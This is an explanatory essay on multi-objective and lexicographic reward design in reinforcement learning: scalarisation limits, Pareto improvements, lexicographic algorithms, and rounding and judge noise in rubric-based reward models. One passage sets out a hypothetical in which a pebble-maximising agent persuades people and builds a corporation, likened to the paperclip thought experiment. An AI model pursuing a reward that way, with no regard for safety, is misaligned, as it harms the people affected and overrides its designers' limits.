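The term 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the journey is safe. If e earns a reward of 5 with γ(e) = 1, and the future has the vector (−0.1, 7.2), then the new vector is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 7.2) = (−0.1, 11.7). The reward of 5 adds only 4.5 because a later crash cancels whatever the taxi has already earned.

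An ordinary decision problem with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary, deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) that is optimal from every starting state. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that this remains true for lexicographic rewards if every diagonal entry of every Γ(e) is below 1.

Safety First doesn't meet this condition, because the first diagonal entry of its matrix is 1. The conclusion still holds if γ(e) is always below 1. In each state, we can keep only the actions that allow the lowest possible probability of ever crashing. Any policy that uses only these actions achieves that lowest probability from every state. Choosing among these policies is then an ordinary discounted problem with real-valued rewards, which has a stationary deterministic solution.

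### Constraints and penalties

Designers often handle safety with a constraint instead, maximising one expected return while keeping others within fixed limits. An optimal policy may then have to choose between actions at random. Suppose a fast route earns 10 with a 20% chance of a speeding fine, a slow route earns 4 with no chance of one, and the limit is 10%. Tossing a fair coin between them earns 7 on average with a 10% chance of a fine, which meets the limit and earns more than always taking the slow route.

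These rankings violate independence. The slow route ranks above the fast route, which breaks the limit, but a coin toss between the two ranks above taking the slow route for certain.

It also violates continuity. The slow route ranks between the fair coin toss and the fast route, but any gamble between those two breaks the limit unless it always picks the coin toss. So no such gamble is exactly as good as the slow route. Lexicographic rewards violate only continuity, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* attributes their better-behaved optimal policies to this difference. With constraints, the best stationary policy may also depend on the starting state.

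The three methods can each give a different route. In this table, a crash carries the same penalty as a million minutes of travel.

| Route | Crash risk | Minutes | Minutes plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back road | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Main road | 1 in 10 million | 20 | 20.1 |
| Motorway | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 25 |

The back road is best under lexicographic comparison, the main road under the penalty, and the motorway under a constraint that allows a risk of up to 1 in 50,000.

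The constraint also ignores some strict improvements. If engineers made the motorway ten times safer without making it slower, the constraint would rank the old and new motorways equally, because both meet the limit. The other two methods would rank the new one higher.

### Continuity without completeness

A family of expected utilities can represent an incomplete ranking of lotteries by unanimity only if the ranking satisfies independence and mixture continuity. Mixture continuity requires that if every gamble between x and y with some chance of x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z.

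*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that these two conditions are sufficient when the space of lotteries has countable dimension. The dimension is countable if the set of all outcomes is countable and each lottery has finitely many possible outcomes. The paper also shows that every space of uncountable dimension has some ranking that satisfies both conditions but has no such family.

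An extra axiom, countable domination, closes this gap. It requires a countable set of comparisons such that the value difference in any other comparison is at most a finite multiple of the difference in one of these. The axiom is sufficient alongside the other two conditions, but not necessary.

Pareto comparison of expected scores always has such a family, even with uncountably many criteria, because each criterion is an expected utility. As with known outcomes, having the family doesn't guarantee a single strictly monotone score.

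### Is continuity a reasonable requirement?

Continuity formalises an old idea in economics, that a person will always give up some of one good for enough of another. The best argument for it is everyday behaviour, such as crossing a road to save a little money although doing so slightly raises the chance of being killed. The axiom sets no lower limit on the probability, so someone who would refuse a one-in-a-billion risk can still satisfy it by accepting a far smaller one.

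Absolute priority also has strange consequences when almost every action carries some risk. If staying in the garage were the only way to rule out a crash, a taxi that followed Safety First would never leave.

The usual counterexample to continuity involves gaining a dollar, keeping a comfortable status quo and being tortured to death. McCarthy and colleagues report the common view that a rational person may prefer the status quo to every gamble between the dollar and the torture. People's willingness to cross roads doesn't refute this view, because how they behave doesn't establish what rationality requires. Russell finds the arguments for the case-by-case principle strong and those for continuity much weaker, and suggests that continuity may be just a convenient simplification. Blume and colleagues note a similar complaint by Marcel Richter.

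McCarthy and colleagues also argue from incompleteness. For complete rankings that satisfy independence, mixture continuity is equivalent to the Archimedean axiom, which requires that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x with some small chance of z is still better than y. The two conditions are not equivalent for incomplete rankings, although they seem to rest on the same intuition.

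Pareto comparison satisfies mixture continuity but violates the Archimedean axiom, even though it gives no criterion priority over another. Suppose taxi B scores 7, 8 and 6 for safety, timeliness and energy saving, taxi A scores 7, 5 and 6, and taxi Z scores 7, 5 and 5. B is a strict improvement on A, and A on Z. But a gamble that gives B with even a tiny chance of Z instead has an expected energy-saving score below 6, so it is not better than A.

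These arguments make it hard to treat continuity as a requirement of rationality, but a designer can have good practical reasons to accept it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* limits lexicographic rewards to objectives that can't be traded off, and acknowledges that such cases may be uncommon. A designer who wants absolute priority can still satisfy continuity when there are finitely many lotteries to compare, because a large enough finite penalty ranks them the same way absolute priority would.

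## Does the limit bind in reinforcement learning?

In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, one scalar reward can respect every strict improvement in expected return, even with uncountably many criteria. This is because the same finite list of numbers determines a policy's score on every criterion. Scalar rewards have other limits, even with only two criteria. They can't reproduce most rankings of policies or single out every undominated policy.

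### One reward for uncountably many criteria

Suppose a decision process has n state-action pairs. Each criterion k has a reward table Rₖ with one real number for each pair, so Rₖ is a point in n-dimensional space. A policy's score on criterion k is its expected return under Rₖ. For now, all criteria share a discount factor γ below 1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, write the expected return in a way that separates the policy from the reward. For each pair, the policy's occupancy vector m(π) gives the expected number of times that the policy π visits the state and takes the action, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each reward by its entry in m(π) and adding up the results gives the expected return:

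Jₖ(π) = Rₖ · m(π).

**Theorem (finite decision processes).** For any set of reward tables, however large, there is a single reward table R whose expected return rises with every strict improvement.

**Proof.** Any set of points in n-dimensional space contains a countable list that comes arbitrarily close to all of them. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be such a list of the criteria's tables, and let |Tᵢ| be the largest absolute value in Tᵢ. Define

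R = the sum of 2⁻ⁱ Tᵢ/(1 + |Tᵢ|) over all i.

This sum is finite because no entry of the ith term exceeds 2⁻ⁱ in size. Suppose π is a strict improvement on π′, and let d = m(π) − m(π′). Then Rₖ · d is at least 0 for every criterion k and positive for some criterion j. Rⱼ · d stays positive under a small enough change to Rⱼ, so Tᵢ · d is positive for some Tᵢ close to Rⱼ. Therefore R · d has no negative terms and at least one positive term, so π has a higher expected return than π′ under R.

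The countable-detection lemma would already give a strictly monotone score for policies. This proof gives an ordinary reward, which is more useful because an agent can receive it step by step.

Suppose a taxi makes one trip, by either the fast road or the scenic road. For each real number θ from 0 to 1, one criterion gives the fast road a reward of 1 and the scenic road a reward of θ. A taxi that takes the fast road with probability p has an expected reward of p + θ(1 − p) on that criterion. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.1(1 − θ), which is a gain on every criterion except θ = 1, where the expected reward doesn't change.

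The criteria with rational θ come arbitrarily close to all the others. If we list these criteria in the order θ = 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, … and weight them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the combined reward is 1 for the fast road and about 0.37 for the scenic road. The taxi's expected reward then rises from about 0.75 to 0.81.

If θ could go up to 2, some criteria would favour the scenic road. Any change in p would then lower the score on at least one criterion, so there would be no strict improvements to respect.

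Finitely many tables are enough. In the taxi example, every Pareto improvement strictly improves the single criterion θ = 1/2. In general, Carathéodory's theorem on cones implies that R is a weighted sum of at most n of the criteria's tables.

### When the limit can return

Theorem 1, the impossibility result for uncountably many criteria, requires uncountably many scores that can vary independently. A finite process lacks these because the n entries of the occupancy vector determine every score. In the speed-limit ride, however, time is continuous, and each moment has its own state and its own criterion, which rewards good driving only at that moment. Any two of these criteria disagree by a fixed amount at some moment, so no countable list comes close to all of them.

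A single reward can exist even when the process is infinite. Suppose there are countably many states and actions, and each reward table is bounded. The expected discounted visits to all state-action pairs sum to 1/(1 − γ), so all but finitely many pairs together have almost no effect on the comparison of two policies. A countable list of tables is therefore still enough to detect every improvement. The same is true if states and actions form a closed, bounded region of a finite-dimensional space and every reward is continuous on it. The limit can bind only if there are uncountably many states or actions and the rewards can be discontinuous, or if the criteria aren't expected returns.

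If the criteria have different discount factors, each factor has its own occupancy vector. A strictly monotone score for policies still exists, because a small change in the rewards or the discount factor changes the expected return only slightly. But this score might not equal the expected return under any single reward table. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Pitis, Bailey and Ba that maximising a sum of rewards with different discount factors can require a policy that changes over time.

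### Which rankings can a scalar reward reproduce?

A designer who only has to respect strict improvement can rank incomparable policies in any way. Skalse and Abate study the harder problem of reproducing a given complete ranking. They consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on finitely many criteria, and allow only Markov rewards.

They prove that if a scalar Markov reward reproduces such a ranking, the ranking is given by a weighted sum w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ, where each weight can be positive, negative or zero.

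The proof uses the fact that, under a scalar reward, the expected return is a linear function of the occupancy vector m(π). If the ranking depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, any two policies that match on all of them must have the same expected return. A linear function that is constant whenever k other linear functions are constant must be a weighted sum of those functions, plus a constant. This argument needs only one point in the interior of the set of occupancy vectors, so it still holds even though the published proof describes the set as open, which isn't quite right because deterministic policies lie on the boundary.

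The table applies this result to a positively weighted sum and to four rules that Skalse and Abate define. It also tests whether each rule is strictly monotone, using policies with two expected returns and thresholds of 4.

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Is it strictly monotone? | When can a scalar Markov reward reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weights | By the weighted sum | Yes | Always |
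| LexMax | By the first return, then the second, and so on | Yes | Only if all criteria that distinguish policies rank them in the same or exactly the opposite way |
| MaxMin | By the lowest return | No: (1, 5) and (1, 9) tie | Only if one criterion has the lowest return under every policy |
| MaxSat | By the number of thresholds met | No: (5, 5) and (5, 9) tie | Only if all policies meet the same thresholds |
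| ConSat | By the first return until it reaches its threshold, then by the second | No: (5, 5) and (9, 5) tie | Only if both criteria rank policies alike, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy meets it |

A scalar reward can't reproduce LexMax. To do so, it could never reverse a strict comparison on the first criterion. With linear functions, it would then have to rank policies by that criterion alone, so it couldn't use the second to break ties.

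MaxMin, MaxSat and ConSat are poor evidence that scalar rewards miss strict improvements, because these rules ignore some strict improvements themselves. However, ranking policies by their lowest return plus 0.01 times their total return is strictly monotone, and in general no scalar Markov reward reproduces that ranking either, because it is not linear.

Skalse and Abate use a demanding definition of a task, which is a ranking of all policies. If a task were just one stationary, deterministic policy, a designer could reward that policy's actions and nothing else. They require a full ranking because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. That is a good reason to care about more than the best policy, but it doesn't show that a designer needs one exact ranking of all policies.

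### What positive weights can and can't select

With finitely many criteria, a policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of them is always undominated, and the same is true for any other strictly monotone score. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the weighted-sum result and credits it to a 1999 book by Miettinen.

Positive weights are also necessary for a Markov reward to respect every strict improvement, provided at least one policy strictly improves on another. Suppose a reward R doesn't rank policies like any positively weighted sum of the criteria. Then, by Tucker's theorem on linear inequalities, some change of policy raises at least one criterion and lowers none, but doesn't raise R. This argument assumes that the available policies include those that choose actions at random.

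Positive weights can't select every undominated policy if the agent has to be deterministic. Suppose the only deterministic policies have expected returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), none of which dominates another. Weights of w and 1 − w give them scores of 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no weighting selects (4, 4).

A designer can still get (4, 4) by rewarding the third policy's actions directly. None of the three deterministic policies strictly improves on another, so this reward respects strict improvement among them. But if the agent can choose between the first two policies by tossing a fair coin, its expected return is (5, 5). This strictly improves on (4, 4), yet the direct reward ranks it below the third policy.

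Randomising therefore removes (4, 4) from the undominated policies. In a finite process with randomised policies, the possible expected returns form a convex region with finitely many corners, and every undominated point maximises some positively weighted sum, though other points may tie with it. With equal weights, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all have the same score, so maximising the sum doesn't favour the balanced policy over the extremes. Any other weights favour one of the extremes.

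Randomising also isn't always acceptable. If the two returns are the benefits to two passengers, the coin toss leaves one passenger with nothing on every trip, while (4, 4) gives both something.

### How many trade-offs do weights find in practice?

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested this on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasures are farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The version used has ten Pareto-optimal solutions, with a concave front like the one formed by (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10).

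The experiments compared three methods, with results averaged over ten trials. The first trained a separate agent for each of 11 weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, for 400,000 steps each. The second, Chebyshev scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The third, Pareto Q-learning, keeps a set of undominated return vectors and needs no weights.

| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
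|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Linear weights found only the two extremes of the ten solutions. Missing the other eight barely lowers the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of returns the solutions dominate, because the two extremes alone cover 97% of the hypervolume of all ten.

Many of the missing solutions matter only if the submarine can't choose between treasures at random. The two extreme solutions have discounted returns of (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64). Choosing the distant treasure one time in three, and the nearest one otherwise, gives an average of about (6.87, −3.55). This is better on both criteria than (6.78, −7.46), one of the ten solutions.

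Chebyshev scalarisation can reach concave parts of the front, but it isn't strictly monotone because, like MaxMin, it ignores gains on any criterion that isn't currently the worst. It also did worse than linear weights in Shah and Jeewa's other experiment, a Four-Room environment with three objectives and 64 weightings. Chebyshev found 9 solutions with a hypervolume of about 49, while linear weights found 12 with a hypervolume of about 71. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle that many states and actions, so the experiment doesn't show how many solutions both methods missed.

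These results matter most to a designer who wants to see the available trade-offs before choosing one, since a designer who already knows the weights needs only one solution.

### Is scalar reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that minimises hunger, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals. The hypothesis uses scalar rewards, which the paper says can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk.

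Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that weighted combinations miss solutions in concave regions of the Pareto front and that no scalar can represent lexicographic order. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case, but Vamplew and colleagues argue that it is the general one, since a scalar is a vector with one entry and methods for vector rewards therefore also cover scalar rewards.

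These points are correct about which goals a reward can express, but they don't refute the original hypothesis, which is about the abilities an agent develops while pursuing one goal. Silver and colleagues distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express all goals. An agent could develop language and planning while maximising a weighted sum, even if no weighted sum captures everything its designer wants.

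Whether a scalar reward can express risk aversion depends on what information the reward can use. A risk-averse person might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A Markov reward therefore can't express risk aversion by transforming another Markov reward's returns nonlinearly. But Silver and colleagues let the environment respond to the whole history, so in a task that ends, it could give a reward at the last step equal to a risk-averse function of the total.

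A reward given at the end of each trip can also favor balanced results on that trip, for example if it equals the lowest score plus 0.01 times the total. But it can't reproduce MaxMin on expected returns. If policies with expected returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) get the same expected reward, a coin toss between them gets that reward too, but MaxMin ranks the coin toss higher because its expected returns are (5, 5).

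Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger practical argument that keeping criteria separate helps when goals change. An agent that learns about each criterion separately can switch to new weights almost immediately, while an agent that learns only from the weighted sum has no record of the individual criteria. Separate criteria also make decisions easier to explain, because the agent can show which trade-off it made. They propose a cycle in which the agent learns several policies, an overseer selects one, and people review the results and adjust the choice.

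Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of an AI that consumes all resources to make paperclips. Adding safety to the reward with a positive weight would make the agent choose the safer of two equally productive policies, but it wouldn't settle how many pebbles should make up for a loss of safety.

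Part of the dispute is about animals. Vamplew and colleagues point to separate drives such as hunger, thirst and avoiding pain. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having many drives doesn't by itself defeat scalar reward, because a fixed function can combine the drives and the animal's state can include whatever changes their importance. They think the difficulty comes from drives that set limits, such as the need to keep risk within a survival budget while gathering food. Such a limit acts as a constraint, so the best policy may have to be random, whereas a scalar reward never requires a random policy.

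### Do vector rewards express more?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), which contains Abel's theorem on acceptable policies, studies scalar rewards in finite environments with deterministic policies. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, extends this work to vector rewards. There, a policy is acceptable if its expected return on every entry of the reward vector reaches a lower bound.

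In Miura's example, an agent has two states and two actions. The two acceptable policies are those that use action 2 in exactly one state. As with the coast and hill roads, no scalar Markov reward can make only these two policies optimal.

A reward vector with two entries can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones. Action 1 earns (0, 0), action 2 earns (1, −1), and the discounted totals of the two entries must be at least 2 and −8. The discounted number of times the agent uses action 2 must therefore be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, that number is 0 for a policy that never uses action 2 and 10 for one that always uses it, so both fail. For the two acceptable policies, it is between 2 and 8.

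Miura also gives general conditions for a finite set of good policies and a finite set of bad ones:

- A vector reward with suitable bounds exists exactly when no bad policy's occupancy vector is a mixture of the good ones.
- One entry is enough exactly when no mixture of good occupancy vectors equals a mixture of bad ones.

If all policies are deterministic and no good policy has the same occupancy vector as a bad one, a suitable reward vector always exists. It needs at most one entry per bad policy.

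So vectors with lower bounds express more goals than scalars, but they don't respect more strict improvements, because a gain above the bound changes nothing. In the two-state example, one entry is always the negative of the other, so no policy is a strict improvement on any other. Miura leaves the comparison of vectors by Pareto dominance to future work.

### How an agent learns lexicographic priorities

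Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms for LexMax. One of them keeps a separate estimate of each action's long-term value for every reward. In each state, it works as follows:

1. Find the highest value on the first reward, and keep every action within a tolerance τ of it.
2. Among those actions, find the highest value on the second reward, and again keep every action within τ of it.
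3. Continue through the remaining rewards, then choose at random among the actions that are left.

When the algorithm updates its estimates for a reward, it considers only actions that survive the comparisons on all higher-priority rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in a finite process, it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, its learning rates shrink suitably and τ is small enough.

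Their condition on τ requires it to be smaller than every difference between two actions' values. If two actions tie, that difference is zero, so no positive τ meets the condition, yet a lower priority matters only when actions tie. The condition should instead require τ to be smaller than the smallest non-zero difference.

The tolerance keeps noise in the estimates from breaking ties that the second reward should decide. Wray and colleagues used the same idea for planning in 2015 and called the permitted loss "slack". Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on each of the first two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 1.

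Slack can make the algorithm miss strict improvements. If τ = 1, an action with values (8, 6) and one with values (7.2, 6) both survive, and the algorithm chooses between them at random. A simple fix is to choose the surviving action with the highest weighted sum, with all weights positive. Any strict improvement on a surviving action also survives, so the chosen action is undominated.

Slack can also produce cycles. Suppose the slack is 1 and taxis D, E and F have safety and timeliness scores of (8, 4), (7.2, 6) and (6.4, 8). E beats D and F beats E on timeliness, because the safety scores in each pair differ by less than 1. But D beats F on safety, so no numerical score can represent all three comparisons.

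Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards on random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions. They also compared several versions of their method with other algorithms on safety tasks, with mixed results. In a simulated cart task, one version behaved safely and earned the highest reward among the safer methods. On a grid with unsafe squares, the same version was the safest but earned no reward. At a busy road junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver, though all of them learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but a car that gets better at reaching its destination without getting safer would be a poor result in practice.

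Tolerances also need tuning to the scale of the rewards. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this tuning by using gradients, which show how a small change in the policy's parameters affects each expected return. The method looks for the change closest to what the lowest-priority task needs, among those that make no task worse to a first approximation. If no such change exists, it drops the lowest-priority task and tries again. Its search is up to 20 times faster than general-purpose solvers, and it remains faster with fewer than 100 objectives.

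*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) finds a theoretical advantage for learning by priority in one-step decisions. In the most favourable case, its bound on regret, the reward an agent loses while learning, grows with √m for m objectives, while the bound for a scalarised baseline grows with m. For 100 objectives, these factors are 10 and 100.

### Can a large weight replace absolute priority?

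With finitely many options, a weighted sum of rewards selects the same option as lexicographic comparison if the higher-priority reward has a large enough weight. *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two rewards as part of a method for training language models. Each option has a task reward, such as accuracy, and a behavioural reward, such as brevity. The selected option is the one with the highest behavioural reward, with ties broken by task reward.

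**Lemma (large weight).** The option i* is the unique maximiser of x + αy if α is greater than

(x(i) − x(i*))/(y(i*) − y(i))

for every option i that has a lower y and a higher x than i*.

**Proof.** An option with the same y as i* has a lower x, so it loses. An option with a lower y also loses, because α times its shortfall in y exceeds any advantage it has in x.

Suppose three taxis have safety scores y of 9, 8 and 5, and earnings x of 2, 5 and 10, and each taxi's total reward is αy + x. The first taxi, which is the safest, outscores the second when α > 3/1 = 3 and the third when α > 8/4 = 2. With α = 4, the totals are 38, 37 and 30, so the safest taxi has the highest total. With α = 2, they are 20, 21 and 20, so the second taxi does.

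Zhang and colleagues call accuracy the primary reward, but in this lemma behaviour has absolute priority over it. A wrong answer with perfect style could therefore rank above a correct answer with slightly worse style.

The lemma is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on LexMax. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight ranks them all in lexicographic order. If the agent can randomise, two policies can differ by an arbitrarily small amount on the first criterion, so no finite weight ranks all policies correctly. A large enough weight still identifies the best policy correctly, because some deterministic policy always maximises a weighted sum.

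In practice, the designer may not know the smallest gap in advance. The weights also grow quickly with the number of criteria. If ten criteria have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, weights of 1, 11, 11², ..., 11⁹ (about 2.4 billion) reproduce lexicographic order exactly. For totals near 20 billion, standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2,048 apart. The three lowest-weighted criteria can change the total by at most 1,330, so rounding can erase their effect.

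*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) compared a lexicographic planner with weighted sums. The planner put maximizing clearance from obstacles first and minimizing path length second. It reliably came close to the lexicographic solution, while weights of (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.05) did not. The paper concludes that no fixed weights reliably work. Two sets of weights alone can't establish that, but the conclusion makes sense for continuous paths, where the difference in clearance between two paths can be arbitrarily small.

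When scores are yes-or-no, the gaps between them are known and a suitable weight is easy to find. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses a checklist with five primary and four secondary items. It describes its reward as lexicographic. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward is the total number of items it meets.

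This reward can fall when an idea strictly improves. An idea that meets three primary and all four secondary items scores 7. If it meets one more primary item and loses nothing, its score drops to 4. Giving each primary item a weight of 5 and each secondary item a weight of 1 fixes this. The two ideas then score 19 and 24. Every extra item raises the reward, and one primary item outweighs all four secondary ones.

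## What happens when a reward model scores many criteria?

The answers a language model can write form a countable set, so some scalar reward respects every strict Pareto improvement among them, however many criteria there are. The rewards designers use can still miss improvements, because a computer may round them away, a judge may make mistakes, or the rule that combines the scores may ignore some gains. Rounding rarely matters for rubrics of ordinary length, but judging mistakes and the combination rule often do.

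### How a reward model turns an answer into a number

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a long list of numbers called its final hidden state. A linear layer called a head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to give the reward.

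The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, the Bradley–Terry loss is

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training reduces the loss by scoring preferred answers higher. But the model never receives a list of criteria, so nothing guarantees that an answer that is more accurate and otherwise equal gets a higher reward.

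A multi-head reward model has a separate head for each attribute, such as correctness or coherence, trained to match ratings of that attribute. If each head is linear, any fixed weighted sum of their scores equals the score of one linear head whose weights are the same weighted sum of theirs. Combining the heads this way therefore can't express more than one head can. The heads can still learn a different combined score than a single head would, because their training data are different.

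### Rubrics for each prompt

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion is essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

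HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, also uses a separate rubric for each conversation. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop it. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that the score is the sum of the points for every criterion that applies, divided by the sum of the positive points.

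### How many different values a reward needs

A strictly monotone reward for n yes-or-no criteria needs at least n + 1 distinct values. Counting the criteria met uses exactly n + 1.

Full lexicographic priority over n pass/fail criteria needs 2ⁿ reward values, because it never ties two answers that meet different sets of criteria. Writing the verdicts as a binary number, with the top-priority criterion as the first digit, gives exactly 2ⁿ values.

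Sixteen bits can store 65,536 different values. That is enough for a strictly monotone reward on 65,535 criteria, but a reward that puts the criteria in strict priority order can cover only 16. With a 16-bit floating-point number, the strict-priority limit is at most 15, because some bit patterns stand for infinity or for results that aren't numbers. These counts assume that every combination of verdicts is possible.

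### When rounding erases a criterion

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, stores seven bits after the leading 1, which gives it eight significant bits. It can store every whole number up to 256, but the next is 258. The number 257 lies halfway between them, and the standard rule rounds it to the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which is 256. A program that counts criteria one by one in bfloat16 therefore never gets past 256.

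With shrinking weights, rounding erases improvements much sooner. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, an answer that meets the first criterion scores at least 0.5. In double precision, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart. The 54th criterion adds only half that gap, so 0.5 + 2⁻⁵⁴ rounds to 0.5.

| Format | Significant bits | A running count stops at | First criterion lost with weights 1/2ⁿ |
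|---|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 8 | 256 | 9th |
| Half precision (16 bits) | 11 | 2,048 | 12th |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 24 | 16,777,216 | 25th |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | 54th |

Rounding can also make different averages equal. If a rubric has 300 equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets 296 and one that meets 297 both score 253/256 in bfloat16. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem in search engines, where different relevance scores between 0 and 1 become tied.

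Rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues are too short for rounding to matter. Even with 19 essential criteria and one optional one, meeting the optional criterion raises the reward by 0.3/19.3, or about 0.016. The bfloat16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding doesn't erase the increase.

### How noise hides small weights

Suppose a rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, and the judge has a 10% chance of getting each verdict wrong, independently of the others. Answer x meets criterion k, answer y doesn't, and they match on the other nine criteria.

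With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each weight is larger than all later ones combined, so the first criterion on which the verdicts differ decides which answer wins. On a criterion where the answers really match, the verdicts differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the error is equally likely to favour either answer. The verdicts on all the criteria before k match with probability 0.82ᵏ⁻¹. In that case x wins 90% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Otherwise x wins half the time. So x's overall chance of winning is

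0.5 + 0.4 × 0.82ᵏ⁻¹.

| Criterion on which x is better | Chance that x wins, weights 1/2ⁿ | Chance that x wins, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 90% | 72% |
| 3rd | 77% | 72% |
| 5th | 68% | 72% |
| 10th | 57% | 72% |

Repeating the judgment helps more if the designer removes the noise before applying the weights. Taking the majority of nine verdicts on each criterion before weighting raises the chance for the tenth criterion from 57% to 99%. Averaging the total scores instead takes about 266,000 ratings of each answer to reach 95%.

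Neither method corrects a mistake that the judge makes every time. *RAR^2* (2026) found that a judge model gave more consistent verdicts when it always chose its most likely output, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%.

Estimates of judge noise vary widely. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) collected three verdicts on each criterion for medical and scientific answers, and all three matched 96% of the time. In *RAR^2*, criteria with unstable verdicts made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench.

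To measure instability, *RAR^2* separates two causes of variation. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given answer, the variance of a single verdict is

Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)].

The first term comes from real differences between answers and the second from noise. If the judge passes every answer with probability 0.5, the verdicts vary a lot, but all the variation is noise. One verdict per answer can't separate the two terms, so the method collects several. It then drops a criterion for a given prompt unless there is good evidence that real differences explain at least half the variance of the averaged verdicts.

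Dropping a criterion sets its weight to zero, so an answer that improves only on that criterion gets no extra reward. Even so, filtering raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 46.2% to 49.7%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 69.7% to 74.3%. The unfiltered baseline also averaged repeated verdicts, so the gain didn't come from extra judging alone.

The criteria with the smallest weights may also be the hardest to judge. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judge models assessed the same research reports. Their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.48 on criteria of weight 1, 0.57 on those of weight 2, and 0.53 on those of weight 3.

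### Equal weights don't give equal influence

Some judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A criterion on which the judge is usually confident then moves the total more than one on which it is less confident. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between its average score when an answer meets it and when an answer doesn't. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

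They split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

- the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain
- a correction for the unequal gains
- the remaining noise in the individual scores

Suppose three criteria have gains of 2, 2 and 8. One answer meets only the first two, and the other meets only the third. With equal weights and no noise, their average rewards differ by (2 + 2 − 8)/3, so the answer that meets fewer criteria scores 1.33 higher.

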